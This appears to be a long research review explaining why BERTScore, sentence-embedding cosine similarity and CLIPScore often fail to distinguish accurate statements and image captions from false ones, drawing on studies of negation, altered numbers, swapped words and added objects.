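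*Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) is consistent with the older results. It reports that, for summaries of long narratives, ROUGE tracked human ratings of factuality better than BERTScore did, because exact word matching better captures the characters and places that recur in a story. Methods that check individual claims and take the relationships between characters into account performed best.

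Much of the newer work no longer treats similarity scores as serious candidates for measuring factual accuracy. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, take it as known that BERTScore and its relatives often fail to separate fluent hallucinations from true content, and they test only methods that use large language models or entailment. They took correct answers to 100 questions that people had typed into Google, then had a language model write five versions of each answer, ranging from a faithful paraphrase to a text with errors throughout. In one answer about American independence, the first wrong version dates the Declaration to August 5 instead of July 4, and the last also has the colonies freeing themselves from Spain.

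Gharsallah and colleagues then used Pearson correlation to measure how steadily each method's score fell as the errors accumulated, with −1 being perfect. When a language model graded the answer against the correct one, the correlation was between −0.62 and −0.74, depending on the model. Methods that split the answer into single claims and checked each one reached −0.82 to −0.87. These correlations are far stronger than any in FRANK, but they come from errors that the researchers inserted on purpose. BERTScore also did very well on inserted errors in *GO FIGURE*, but poorly on natural ones.

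The newer checkers also have weaknesses on natural errors. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, re-evaluated five leading factuality metrics on 11 datasets and found that they often gave conflicting results and inaccurate estimates of whole systems' accuracy. The metrics were also biased against heavily paraphrased outputs, so even purpose-built checkers give some advantage to copying. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which language-model judges correlated most strongly with human judgment, but also evidence that such judges recognize faithful statements much better than unfaithful ones. BERTScore's replacements are therefore better but not dependable, and a user who needs to know whether a particular text is accurate still has to check it.

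Newer models can also write more accurate summaries than the references used to score them. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) finds that the reference summaries in XL-Sum, a collection of BBC articles, are significantly less consistent with the articles than model-written summaries are. The paper concludes that scoring the models against these references with ROUGE or BERTScore has no value. A model can lose points for leaving out the reference's mistakes.

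*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), by contrast, reports that human summaries are more accurate than models'. It uses four methods that break summaries into single claims and check them against outside sources, and the human summaries scored higher by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. The two findings can be reconciled. According to the paper, people tend to add outside information deliberately, as context, while models more often make it up. A check against the article alone penalizes both kinds of addition, while a check against outside sources penalizes only the false ones. BERTScore can't make this distinction, whichever text it compares the summary with. For example, if a journalist adds a correct date and a model invents one, neither date has a good match in the article.

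## Which false statements keep a high text-similarity score, and why?

A false statement keeps a high text-similarity score when it reuses most of the wording of a true one, because the score mostly reflects the words they share. Changing a number, adding "not", swapping two names or replacing a word with its opposite can make a sentence false while leaving nearly all its words the same. A true sentence that gives the original facts in different words can easily score lower.

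### A false sentence that outscores a true one

Suppose the reference is "The drug reduced deaths by 12 percent in adults" and that it is correct. One system writes "The drug reduced deaths by 21 percent in adults", which is false. Another writes "The medicine cut adult mortality by 12%", which is true. The similarity scores that follow are invented.

Eight of the nine words in the false sentence also appear in the reference. Their cosines would be slightly below 1, because contextual embeddings depend on the surrounding words and one of those has changed. Say that each of the eight has a cosine of 0.98 with its counterpart, and that "21" has a cosine of 0.85 with "12". Precision, recall and F1 are then all the same:

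(8 × 0.98 + 0.85) / 9 = 0.966

In the paraphrase, "the", "by" and "12" match the reference almost perfectly, but "medicine" only resembles "drug", and "mortality" only resembles "deaths". If the best matches average 0.91 in both directions, F1 is 0.91, which is lower than the false sentence's 0.966.

This result hardly depends on the figure of 0.85. The cosine between "12" and "21" would have to drop below 0.35 before the false sentence scored lower than the paraphrase. Even then, BERTScore would match "21" with any other word in the reference that was closer, such as "percent". Giving more weight to rare words wouldn't necessarily help either. If the number counted five times as much as each of the other words, the false sentence would still score 0.93. The amount of rewording in the true sentence matters more. A paraphrase that kept nearly all the original words might average 0.97, which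 is higher than the false sentence's weighted score of 0.93.

### Averaging dilutes the decisive word

The wrong number lowers one word's similarity by 0.13, which lowers the false sentence's score by 0.014 after division by nine. In a 60-word summary, the same mistake would lower the score by 0.002. Even if "21" had a cosine of 0 with every word in the reference, a 60-word summary whose other words all matched at 0.98 would score 0.964. The longer the text, the less any one error can lower its score, although a single wrong figure can make a long summary just as misleading as a short one.

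Sentence embeddings, which represent a whole text by one vector, have a similar weakness. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, notes that swapping one word changes the similarity less as the text gets longer. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about possible funding for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98. The version that contradicts the original is therefore scored as closer to it than the version that sounds more confident. This is only one sentence, but it illustrates how little a small word may affect the vector for a long text.

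### Opposites and numbers have similar embeddings

Dilution does more damage because the decisive word usually still matches fairly well. Words that can fill the same blank, such as "upheld" and "lifted", tend to get nearby vectors. Almost any number fits in "reduced deaths by ___ percent", and both "reduced" and "increased" fit in "the drug ___ deaths".

Morris wrote a program that replaces words with their opposites, keeping only replacements to which a language model assigns a high probability in context. It turned "Two men are sitting down" into "Two women are standing down". The Universal Sentence Encoder, a sentence-embedding model from Google, gave the pair a cosine similarity of 0.93. At the time, researchers looking for rewordings that confuse text classifiers without changing the meaning often used this encoder to check that the meaning was preserved. They used a cutoff of 0.5 or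 0.8, and this pair would pass either one.

*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) compared many kinds of change using DEMETR, a collection of translations with deliberate errors. These are some of the results for all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used sentence-embedding model. A higher number means the cosine score reacted more strongly.

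| Change to the translation | Reaction of the score |
|---|---|
| Replaced by an unrelated translation | 0.98 |
| Negated | 0.14 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.07 |
| Final punctuation mark removed | 0.02 |
| Number replaced | 0.01 |
| Gender changed | 0.01 |

Negating a sentence affected the similarity score about a seventh as much as replacing it with an unrelated one. Changing a number affected the score less than deleting the full stop did.

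False statements can keep a high score partly because of how similarity is usually defined. Researchers often test sentence embeddings against human ratings on a standard scale, which Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, rescales to run from 0 to 1. Two texts get 0.2 if they aren't equivalent but share a topic, and 0.6 if they are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. A rater following this scale could reasonably give 0.6 to a sentence with the wrong number. Cao points out that the scale is mainly about topic and doesn't account for negation. Even a model that agreed perfectly with such ratings would not be a detector of false statements.

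### Similarity has no direction

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the order of the two texts being compared. Neither does BERTScore's F1, because swapping the texts only swaps precision and recall. But whether one text follows from another does depend on the order. An article reporting that a drug reduced deaths in adults and children supports a summary that mentions only adults, but an article that mentions only adults doesn't support a summary that adds children. Both cases compare the same two sentences, so F1 is the same, even though only the first summary is accurate.

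Precision penalizes a summary for adding "children" if the article contains nothing similar, but not for leaving the word out. But it depends only on whether each word in the summary has a counterpart in the article, and a summary can be wrong even when every word has one. Suppose the article's sentence is "The drug did not reduce deaths" and the summary is "The drug did reduce deaths." Every word of the summary appears in the article, so the missing "not" can lower precision only indirectly, by changing the contextual embeddings of the words around it. Recall is more sensitive in this case, because "not" has no exact match in the summary, but recall also penalizes everything that a summary rightly leaves out.

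An entailment model, by contrast, reads the two texts in a fixed order, which may partly explain why such models did better than BERTScore on most of the datasets in *TRUE*.

### Most of a BERTScore comes from shared topics and common words

The examples so far concern small changes to single sentences. In *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2020) asked how much of a whole summary's BERTScore comes from information that the summary and the reference share.

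Deutsch and Roth used summaries that experts had annotated with the Pyramid Method. An annotator divides the summaries into small units of meaning and marks every phrase that expresses each unit. Two phrases with the same mark express the same information, and because the annotation is exhaustive, Deutsch and Roth could assume that phrases with no mark in common express different information.

BERTScore's recall adds up one cosine for each word in the reference, so Deutsch and Roth could separate the cosines between words in phrases marked as expressing the same thing from all the others. On summaries from a 2008 competition, these words supplied 15% of BERTScore on average, compared with 25% of ROUGE-1. The rest came from matches between words in phrases that expressed different things.

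A second analysis sorted the matches by grammar. It counted nouns, names, numbers, single verbs and similar keywords as signs of topic. It counted a verb as information only if the verb matched together with its subject or object. For BERTScore on the 2008 summaries, topic matches made up 57.9% of the score, very common words such as "the" and "of" made up 32.4%, and information matches made up 0.9%. A match could belong to more than one group or to none. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, information matches made up 3.2% of the score.

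These percentages describe what a score consists of, not what makes one summary score higher than another. If all summaries got about the same credit for common words, that credit would have little effect on the ranking. The grammatical test is also strict, since "the drug cut deaths" and "deaths fell because of the drug" express much the same information without a matching pair of verb and subject. And BERTScore matches every word with one in the other text, however poor the match, while ROUGE-1 matches only identical words. The gap between 15% and 25% is therefore weak evidence that BERTScore is worse than ROUGE-1.

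Deutsch and Roth also have some evidence about rankings. They found that ten other metrics all correlated more strongly with ROUGE than with the scores that experts gave by the Pyramid Method. One of the ten was MoverScore, which is closely related to BERTScore and also matches BERT embeddings.

If most of the score comes from topic matches, a summary can get most of the score by mentioning the right people, places and events, whatever it claims about them. That fits FRANK, which found little relation between BERTScore and errors that put an article's own people and events in the wrong roles.

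### What happens to the score when a sentence becomes false

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that searches for damaging edits that BERTScore does not penalize. It starts with a human translation of a German sentence. At each step it tries deleting each word, or replacing it with one of up to 16 alternatives, eight that RoBERTa predicts for that position and eight whose embeddings are closest to the original word's. It keeps the edit that leaves BERTScore highest, then repeats the process until it has changed a set amount of the text.

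Edits to articles, numbers and pronouns were especially common among the results. BERTScore rose by 0.28% when "seven coworkers" was changed to "eight coworkers", and by 0.17% when "He thinks" was changed to "They thinks". Several other metrics fell sharply on the edited texts, while BERTScore fell only slightly.

The program searched for these examples, so they show what can happen but not how often. When He and colleagues turned the patterns into general rules, such as exchanging pronouns, and applied them to the whole dataset, the edits misled BERTScore on only some of the sentences. BERTScore also passed their ordinary tests with negated sentences, but a metric could pass if its average score fell by any amount as the number of errors rose.

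The size of the decrease matters more, and Anschütz and colleagues review earlier tests in which it was small. Leung and colleagues compared 20 sentence pairs, some equivalent and some negated, and found that BERTScore and similar metrics gave the negated ones high scores. When Koch and colleagues damaged sentences step by step, scores stayed relatively high for negation but fell steadily for other kinds of damage. These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, because negating a sentence usually lowers its BERTScore, but often by less than an accurate paraphrase would.

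Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, set up that comparison directly. Each test used three sentences:

- an original, such as "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California";
- a paraphrase with fairly few of the same words, such as one in which the teenager "is injured by a shark while diving for lobsters";
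- a sentence with almost all the same words but a different meaning, such as "Shark injures 13-year-old on dive lobster in California".

Kaster and colleagues made 1,452 triples from news translations, each containing an original sentence, a paraphrase by a professional translator, and a copy of the original with its nouns shuffled. A measure of meaning should give the paraphrase the higher score. On average, the paraphrase had a word overlap of 0.49 with the original, and the shuffled sentence had 0.99. The metrics they examined, including BERTScore, clearly tended to score the shuffled sentence higher.

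Many of the shuffled sentences are nonsense rather than plausible falsehoods, so they don't quite test truth. But nonsense should be easier to reject, so a metric that scores "dive lobster" above a careful paraphrase can hardly be relied on to penalize a fluent sentence that names the wrong victim.

Kaster and colleagues also estimated how much different kinds of similarity contribute to each metric. They fitted this equation to pairs of translations and references:

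score = α × meaning + β × grammar + γ × shared words + δ × word forms + error

Human ratings measured meaning, and a simple count measured shared words. All the quantities were expressed in standard deviations, so the weights are comparable. For BERTScore, the weight was 0.61 for shared words and 0.27 for meaning. On a separate set of sentence pairs, the weights were 0.67 and 0.12. Human ratings are noisy, which probably makes the weight for meaning look smaller than it is. Even so, BERTScore appears to depend heavily on the word overlap it was designed to improve on. Sentence-BERT, a network trained to represent whole sentences, depended on it less, with weights of 0.22 for shared words and 0.37 for meaning on the translations.

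### Why BERTScore did well on scrambled sentences

BERTScore's inventors reached a more favorable conclusion. Zhang and colleagues tested it on PAWS, whose false paraphrases scramble the words of the original. "Flights from New York to Florida", for example, may become "Flights from Florida to New York". The metric has to give higher scores to true paraphrases than to pairs with different meanings. For comparison, they used ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora. The table gives the ROC AUC as a percentage:

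| Metric | Ordinary question pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 76.1 | 68.5 |
| METEOR | 75.5 | 53.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 74.0 | 53.6 |
| BLEU | 70.7 | 52.7 |

METEOR is an older translation metric that also counts synonyms as matches. The three older metrics in the table fell almost to chance, while BERTScore lost less than eight points. Morris repeated the test with a different sample of 1,000 pairs and got a similar BERTScore figure on PAWS, 66.2.

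Contextual embeddings explain the advantage. "Florida" gets a slightly different vector after "from" than after "to", so swapping the two place names lowers the cosine between its two occurrences below 1. A metric that counts single words can't detect the swap, and one that counts short sequences of words detects it only partly.

This defense is limited because a figure of 68.5 means that BERTScore ranks a random true paraphrase below a random false one almost a third of the time. Its advantage over older metrics also depends on the sentences tested, since ROUGE-L did better than BERTScore on the PAWS data that *TRUE* used.

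BERTScore's advantage on PAWS is compatible with its poor results on Kaster and colleagues' triples. PAWS pairs share nearly all their words whether or not they are paraphrases, so word overlap can't favor the false pairs by much, and a small sensitivity to word order is enough to rank the pairs better than guessing. In the triples made from news translations, the true paraphrase shares far fewer words with the original than the false sentence does, so overlap strongly favors the false sentence.

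The weights from the translation data, 0.27 for meaning and 0.61 for shared words, show when a difference in meaning decides the ranking. Suppose a true sentence is two standard deviations better than a false one on meaning. If both share equally many words with the reference, the true sentence gets a BERTScore 2 × 0.27 = 0.54 standard deviations higher. If the true sentence is also two standard deviations lower on shared words, it still gains 0.54 for meaning but loses 2 × 0.61 = 1.22 for shared words, so it scores 0.68 lower than the false one.

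Kaster and colleagues also ran their three-sentence test on PAWS, choosing 100 triples with as little overlap between the original and the true paraphrase as they could find. The paraphrase's average overlap with the original was still 0.84, compared with 0.94 for the false sentence. With this smaller gap, the metrics showed much less preference for either sentence and on average slightly favored the paraphrase, although BERTScore scored the false sentence higher more often than Sentence-BERT did.

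For someone checking summaries or answers, the news triples are probably the better guide, because nobody ensures that accurate outputs share as many words with the reference as inaccurate ones. A system that misreads one figure may copy everything else, so its output can share more words with the reference than an accurate version that a good writer has completely rephrased.

### Do newer embedding models still fail?

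Embedding models have improved considerably since these tests, and many now start from large language models instead of BERT. But BERTScore for English still usually uses RoBERTa-large, a network from 2019, and those scores have the same weaknesses today. Most of the recent tests measure the cosine between two sentence embeddings, and they show some progress on negation but little on numbers.

Cao tested models that were among the leaders on general benchmarks. One reference sentence was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity." People had rated the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent to it, at 0.96. Yet eight of nine models scored the reference as more similar to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. One of the eight, gte-base-en-v1.5, scored the negation at 0.94 and the paraphrase at 0.82.

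In a larger test, Cao used a program to negate sentences from a standard similarity dataset. For pairs that people had rated between 0.8 and 1 for similarity, the second sentence was closer to the first than the negation was in 77% of cases on average. In the other 23%, the negation was at least as close as a sentence with nearly the same meaning. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 52% of cases.

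The results for numbers are worse. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions with two answers each, identical except for a number. For example, if the question is "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the wrong one gives the investor 5%. A model passes if it rates the right answer as more similar to the question. Thirteen models averaged 54% across number formats, where guessing gives 50%. Those built on large language models averaged 56%, and older designs averaged 51%. They did best on decimals such as 0.5 and no better than guessing on four-digit numbers.

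This task is harder than noticing that 12 has become 21, because the model has to represent which numbers are greater than 15. *TabEmbed* (2026) points to the same difficulty. It compared conditions such as "Revenue greater than 500" with a series of numbers. With Qwen3-Embedding, a recent model from Alibaba, cosine similarity often had almost no correlation with whether a number met the condition. A model trained specifically on tabular data did much better.

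*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested whether closer quantities have closer embeddings, without requiring reasoning. For example, the embedding of "2 meters" should be closer to that of "2.5 meters" than to that of "7 meters". The 24 models got such comparisons right 68% of the time on average, and the best model reached 75%. Newer and larger models had no clear advantage. LaBSE, from 2020, came second, and the largest version of Qwen3-Embedding did slightly worse than the smallest.

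The mistakes depend on how the numbers are written. The two models that Opitz and Michail examined most closely rated "2.5 meters" as more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because both end in ".5". The models also did not consistently give high similarity to equal quantities in different units, such as 1 meter and 100 centimeters. In fact-checking, an answer that converts the units correctly may therefore score lower than a wrong one that keeps the unit and changes the number.

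A possible explanation is that the vectors contain the right information but the cosine gives too little weight to the relevant entries. Opitz and Michail tested this by fitting a formula that could weight each entry separately. This raised the average rank correlation with the true distances only from 0.33 to 0.36.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) offers an explanation for negation and other reversals that also fits the disagreement over PAWS. Frias wrote four variants of each of 20 sentences, two that kept the original meaning and two that reversed it. In each pair, one variant stayed close to the original wording and the other used mostly different words, so meaning and wording varied separately. Frias then tested nine configurations of current embedding models.

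All nine models separated close wording from distant wording almost perfectly, with ROC AUCs between 97.5% and 100%. When Frias compared faithful and reversed sentences with similar word overlap, the best two models reached 79% to 90%, so their embeddings contain information about the reversal. Several others scored above 80% on half the material, while the weakest did no better than guessing.

The results changed when Frias compared reversals that kept the original wording with faithful sentences that replaced it. People usually write this way, because reversing a sentence's meaning takes a word or two, while restating it often takes a new sentence. In 13 of 18 tests the ROC AUC was exactly 0%, so every reversal scored higher than every faithful restatement. Each of these tests had only ten sentences of each kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the direction is clear.

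The polar bear example fits this pattern. A negation that only adds "not" shares seven of eight distinct words with the original, while the paraphrase shares five of ten.

Frias also audited a filter in working software that is meant to flag a rewritten instruction if its meaning has changed. It flags rewrites whose cosine similarity to the original is below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it missed all of them because the lowest cosine was 0.83. One rewrite changed an instruction to "withhold the study drug" from patients with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and scored 0.96. The filter's scores were slightly worse than chance at distinguishing negated rewrites from faithful ones, with ROC AUCs of 43% and 44% on two sets of examples. They did much worse on changed quantities (16% and 7%) and on rewrites that weakened "must" to "should" (0%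 and 12.5%).

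## Can CLIPScore tell a true image caption from a false one?

CLIPScore almost always gives a low score to a caption that belongs to a different picture, and the score usually drops when a caption names one wrong object. When a false caption names the right objects but gets their color, number or arrangement wrong, CLIPScore is little better than guessing at telling it from a true one.

### Agreement with human raters

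Hessel and colleagues made a strong case for CLIPScore in 2021, partly by testing it on Flickr8K-Expert, a collection of 17,000 expert ratings of image-caption pairs. The ratings run from 1, for a caption unrelated to the image, to 4, for one without errors. CLIPScore had a Kendall correlation of 0.512 with these ratings without using any reference captions. SPICE, an older metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions, reached 0.449, and BERTScore reached 0.392, although both had four or five references per image. If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.512 would mean that CLIPScore ranks two captioned images in the same order as the experts about three times out of four.

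Much of this correlation may come from detecting whether the caption matches the image's topic, because the scale has "unrelated" at one end. The correlation doesn't measure how well CLIPScore separates a fully correct caption from one with a small mistake.

Pascal-50S comes closer to answering that, because it sorts its 4,000 caption pairs by type. For each pair, 48 people voted for one of the two captions. The table gives the share of pairs in which a metric scored the majority's choice higher, so random guessing would score 50%.

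| Pair of captions | CLIPScore | SPICE | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human captions, one of them for another image | 99.3% | 96.3% | 90.6% |
| One human and one machine caption | 96.4% | 86.7% | 84.9% |
| Two machine captions | 70.4% | 68.3% | 54.7% |
| Two correct human captions | 56.5% | 63.6% | 60.4% |

The 99.3% means that CLIPScore hardly ever confuses a description of one picture with a description of another. That is an easy test, since even BLEU-4, which only counts shared sequences of words, gets 90.6%. The 56.5% has no bearing on truth, because both captions in those pairs are correct. The voters also didn't see the image and ranked the two captions against a reference caption, so their votes partly reflect which details one person happened to mention. Pairs of machine captions are closest to ordinary use, and on those CLIPScore was only about two points ahead of SPICE.

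Hessel and colleagues also ran a small test on 250 of their own photographs, none of which had ever been online. They collected captions from two systems for each photograph, and three of the researchers looked at the image and picked the more accurate caption. CLIPScore gave the majority's choice the higher score 86% of the time. But the majority chose one system's caption in 81% of these comparisons, so always choosing that system's caption would have done nearly as well.

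CLIPScore can't check anything that the picture doesn't show. On captions for *New York Times* photographs, it agreed with human raters 65% of the time, compared with 93% for METEOR. METEOR had an advantage because the raters picked the caption closer to the published one, which METEOR uses as its reference. For a photo of a room, CLIPScore was higher for "The dining room at Elle Decor", while the raters chose a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York. According to the published caption, the home was part of a tour by that organization, which nobody could learn from the photo.

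CLIP similarity to the image can still be a better sign of hallucination than the probabilities that a vision-language model assigns to its own words. *Seeing Is Believing* (2024) found this in individual sentences that such models had written about images.

### One wrong object

FOIL is a dataset of captions in which only one noun phrase is wrong. For example, "motorcycle" might become "bicycle". Hessel and colleagues compared a true caption with an altered one for each of 32,000 images. CLIPScore scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People are right about 92% of the time on the slightly different task of judging single captions.

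BERTScore did a little better than CLIPScore without using the image. It reached 88.6% with one reference caption and 92.1% with four. The references describe the same picture, so they often contain the word "motorcycle", which gives the true caption an exact match that the false one lacks. The two captions are otherwise identical, so even a small difference decides the comparison.

A later test gave much worse results. *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduced *OHD-Caps*, a benchmark in which the model has to pick the one true caption out of 28. Random guessing would be right 3.6% of the time. ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP that CLIPScore uses, was right 14.3% of the time, and the larger ViT-L/14 was right 19.0% of the time. *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See* (Oh and Hwang, 2025) summarizes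 CLIPScore's accuracy on this benchmark as 10–20%.

The number of options explains much of the gap between 87.2% on FOIL and 14.3% on OHD-Caps. Suppose that the scores of true and false captions follow bell curves of equal width, that the scores are independent, and that a true caption outscores a single false one 87.2% of the time, as in FOIL. The true caption would then outscore all 27 false captions only about 37% of the time. Under the same assumptions, an accuracy of 14.3% corresponds to outscoring a single false caption about 72% of the time. This calculation is rough because the false captions are variants of one another, so their scores are hardly independent. But it suggests that the false captions in OHD-Caps are also harder to reject one at a time than those in FOIL.

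Liu and colleagues' false captions are harder than FOIL captions because most of them add a wrong object and keep all the correct words, whereas a FOIL caption replaces a correct word with a wrong one. Liu and colleagues used an image-segmentation program to list the objects in each picture, then chose nine objects that weren't on the list: three at random, three that were common in the whole dataset, and three that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. GPT-4 then added one, two or three objects from a group to the true caption, which gave 21 false captions per image. For example, "A person on a snowboard weaves down a mountain slope" became "A person with a backpack on a snowboard weaves down a mountain slope".

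Oh and Hwang noticed that CLIP's mistakes on this benchmark tended to be of this kind. For a photo of a woman and two children with a tennis racquet in the street, the highest-scoring caption got all of that right but also mentioned a car and a chair.

The other six false captions per image remove or change something, and some of them aren't clearly false. One for the snowboarding photo is "A snowboard glides down the mountain slope", which leaves out the person but is still true. The 14.3% figure therefore probably understates how often CLIP chooses an accurate caption, though these six are a minority of the false captions.

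Choosing among 28 captions is also a different task from checking a single one. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2026) points out that OHD-Caps tests selecting captions, not writing them. Still, anyone who generates a few dozen captions and keeps the one with the highest CLIPScore faces a similar problem, because a single caption with an invented detail will be chosen over an accurate one if it happens to score highest.

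### Wrong details about the right objects

Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, tested captioning metrics on a model's own mistakes. They took questions about images and a question-answering model's answers, and used a language model to turn each question and answer into a caption. For example, if a photo shows someone in yellow pants near a red car and the model answers "red" when asked about the pants, the false caption says that the pants are red and the true one says that they are yellow.

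CLIPScore failed to rank the true caption higher in 46.34% of 38,383 pairs, only slightly better than chance. Two other metrics that don't use references, PAC-S and UMIC, failed at almost the same rate. PAC-S is also a scaled cosine from a version of CLIP, while UMIC is based on a different model and trained on false captions. People failed in 15.4% of the pairs they judged. Some of these failures come from noise in the data, since human checkers rejected 255 of 2,000 generated captions as incorrect and about one in ten of the supposedly wrong answers was right. But the same noise affected both people and metrics, so it can't explain the difference between them.

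Ahmadi and Agrawal then looked for what does raise the score. For questions about numbers, times, colors and brands, they compared the true caption with three false versions. These are the average CLIPScores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Answer in the caption | Average CLIPScore |
|---|---|
| The name of an object in the image | 0.526 |
| The true answer | 0.501 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 0.474 |
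| A random answer | 0.458 |

In the pants example, a caption saying that the pants are "car" would belong in the first row. It makes no sense, but it names something in the picture, and such captions scored higher on average than true ones.

The score also rises with the number of objects a caption mentions. Simple captions naming one, two and three objects from the image averaged 0.449, 0.512 and 0.561. When Ahmadi and Agrawal scrambled the words of the three-object captions, the average fell only to 0.540, still higher than the average for well-formed captions with two objects. This may help explain the results on OHD-Caps, where the added objects are absent from the image. Some of them, like a car in a street scene, would fit the image well, so naming them may also raise the score.

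CLIPScore is also affected by factors unrelated to accuracy. In *A Diagnostic Framework for Auditing Reference-Free Vision-Language Metrics*, Charles, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested it on captions of the form "There is a dog" for images that contained the named object. Captions for animals scored highest, while captions for people scored 16.2% below the average. Scores also depended on how much of the image the object filled, and peaked at 60–80%. An accurate caption for a person in the distance may therefore score lower than an inaccurate one for a close-up of a dog, which makes any single cutoff for "accurate" unreliable.

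Charles and colleagues also added adjectives such as "American" or "African" to the object's name. "African" lowered the score by 5.5% and "Arabian" by 4.9%, while "American" and "European" lowered it least. A photo of a chair seldom shows where the chair comes from, so it is reasonable for every such adjective to lower the score somewhat, but the differences between them look like a bias from CLIP's training data.

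### Captions as unordered sets of words

Swapping two nouns can make a caption false without changing which words it contains, as in "the plate is on the table" and "the table is on the plate". A model that represented a caption as an unordered set of words would give both sentences the same vector. Both would then get the same score for any image, so the score couldn't show which one was true.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested CLIP on a benchmark they built called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order). Many of its more than 50,000 test cases pair a true caption with a false one made by swapping two of its words, so that "the horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing would be right 50% of the time on these pairs. CLIP was right 56% of the time for spatial relations, 61%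 for verbs, and 62% when the swapped words were attributes, as when "the black jacket and the blue sky" becomes "the blue jacket and the black sky".

Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute these results to how such models learn. They scrambled the words of the captions in two standard collections and tested whether models could still match the captions to their images. Most models did only slightly worse than with the original captions. CLIP is trained on this same matching task, so learning word order would have helped it very little.

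CLIP's embeddings are somewhat sensitive to word order. Another part of ARO asks a model to choose between the original caption and four scrambled versions, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Wu, Li and colleagues repeated this test in *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023), and CLIP chose the original 48% of the time on one collection and 59% on the other. In Ahmadi and Agrawal's experiment, CLIPScore gave a true caption a higher score than a scrambled copy about two thirds of the time. "Bag of words" is therefore an exaggeration, but it is a good approximation for pairs like the plate and the table.

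CLIPScore is especially poor at telling left from right. Charles and colleagues compared captions that placed an object on the correct side of the image with captions that placed it on the wrong side. The correct captions averaged 0.2356 and the wrong ones 0.2354. When captions described the position of one object relative to another, the false ones averaged slightly higher, at 0.2340 against 0.2301 for the true ones.

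### Can ARO's false captions be spotted without the image?

Without seeing a picture, most people would guess that a table isn't on a plate. Wu and colleagues therefore tested GPT-2, a small 2019 language model that can't process images, on ARO. They counted the caption to which GPT-2 assigned the higher probability as its answer.

| ARO test | CLIP | GPT-2 without the image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
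| Relations | 59.8% | 85.1% | 50% |
| Attributes | 61.4% | 76.6% | 50% |
| Word order (COCO) | 47.7% | 95.3% | 20% |
| Word order (Flickr30K) | 59.1% | 96.3% | 20% |

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found similar flaws in all the benchmarks of this type that they examined. A high score on ARO therefore does not prove that a model compares the caption with the image.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made NegCLIP by training CLIP to reject captions with swapped words. Wu and colleagues trained a simplified copy, whose accuracy on attributes was 74.9%, compared with 61.4% for CLIP. But on the roughly 15% of cases where language models give the false caption a higher probability, the copy reached 61.7% and CLIP 57.9%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from learning which sentences are likely.

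The objection does much less to excuse low scores. If a model can pass a test by noticing that a sentence is odd, a result of 60% is worse than it first looks. CLIP scored 57.9% on the cases where plausibility is misleading, which is close to its overall result, so its weakness has little to do with how plausible the captions are. The objection does make ARO less important in practice. Captioning systems seldom write that a table is on a plate, and a metric does little harm by missing errors that those systems rarely make.

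Hsieh and colleagues' own benchmark, SugarCrepe, reduces such giveaways by having language models write fluent, sensible false captions and then filtering them. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) reports that GPT-2 large scored 44.4% on SugarCrepe without the image, below the 50% expected from guessing. Six image-text encoders averaged 81.4%. On ARO, the same six averaged 49.9% for relations and 58.8% for attributes.

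So these encoders can reject many fluent false captions. But the average depends on the mix of errors, and many of SugarCrepe's false captions replace or add something instead of rearranging the same words. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP ViT-B/16 scores only 60.2% on the items that swap two objects. As in FOIL and ARO, CLIP detects a wrong word fairly well but is poor at detecting when the right words are in the wrong roles.

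### Negation

A negated caption can also be false while naming exactly what the image shows. For a photo of a dog on a sofa, "There is no dog on the sofa" is false, but it contains the same two nouns as the true caption, "There is a dog on the sofa".

Ahmadi and Agrawal made true captions from 80,530 yes-or-no questions and then negated them. CLIPScore scored the negated caption higher in 41.36% of cases. True captions averaged 0.457 and negated ones 0.450. This difference is about a quarter of the one they found when they replaced true answers about numbers, times, colors and brands with plausible wrong ones.

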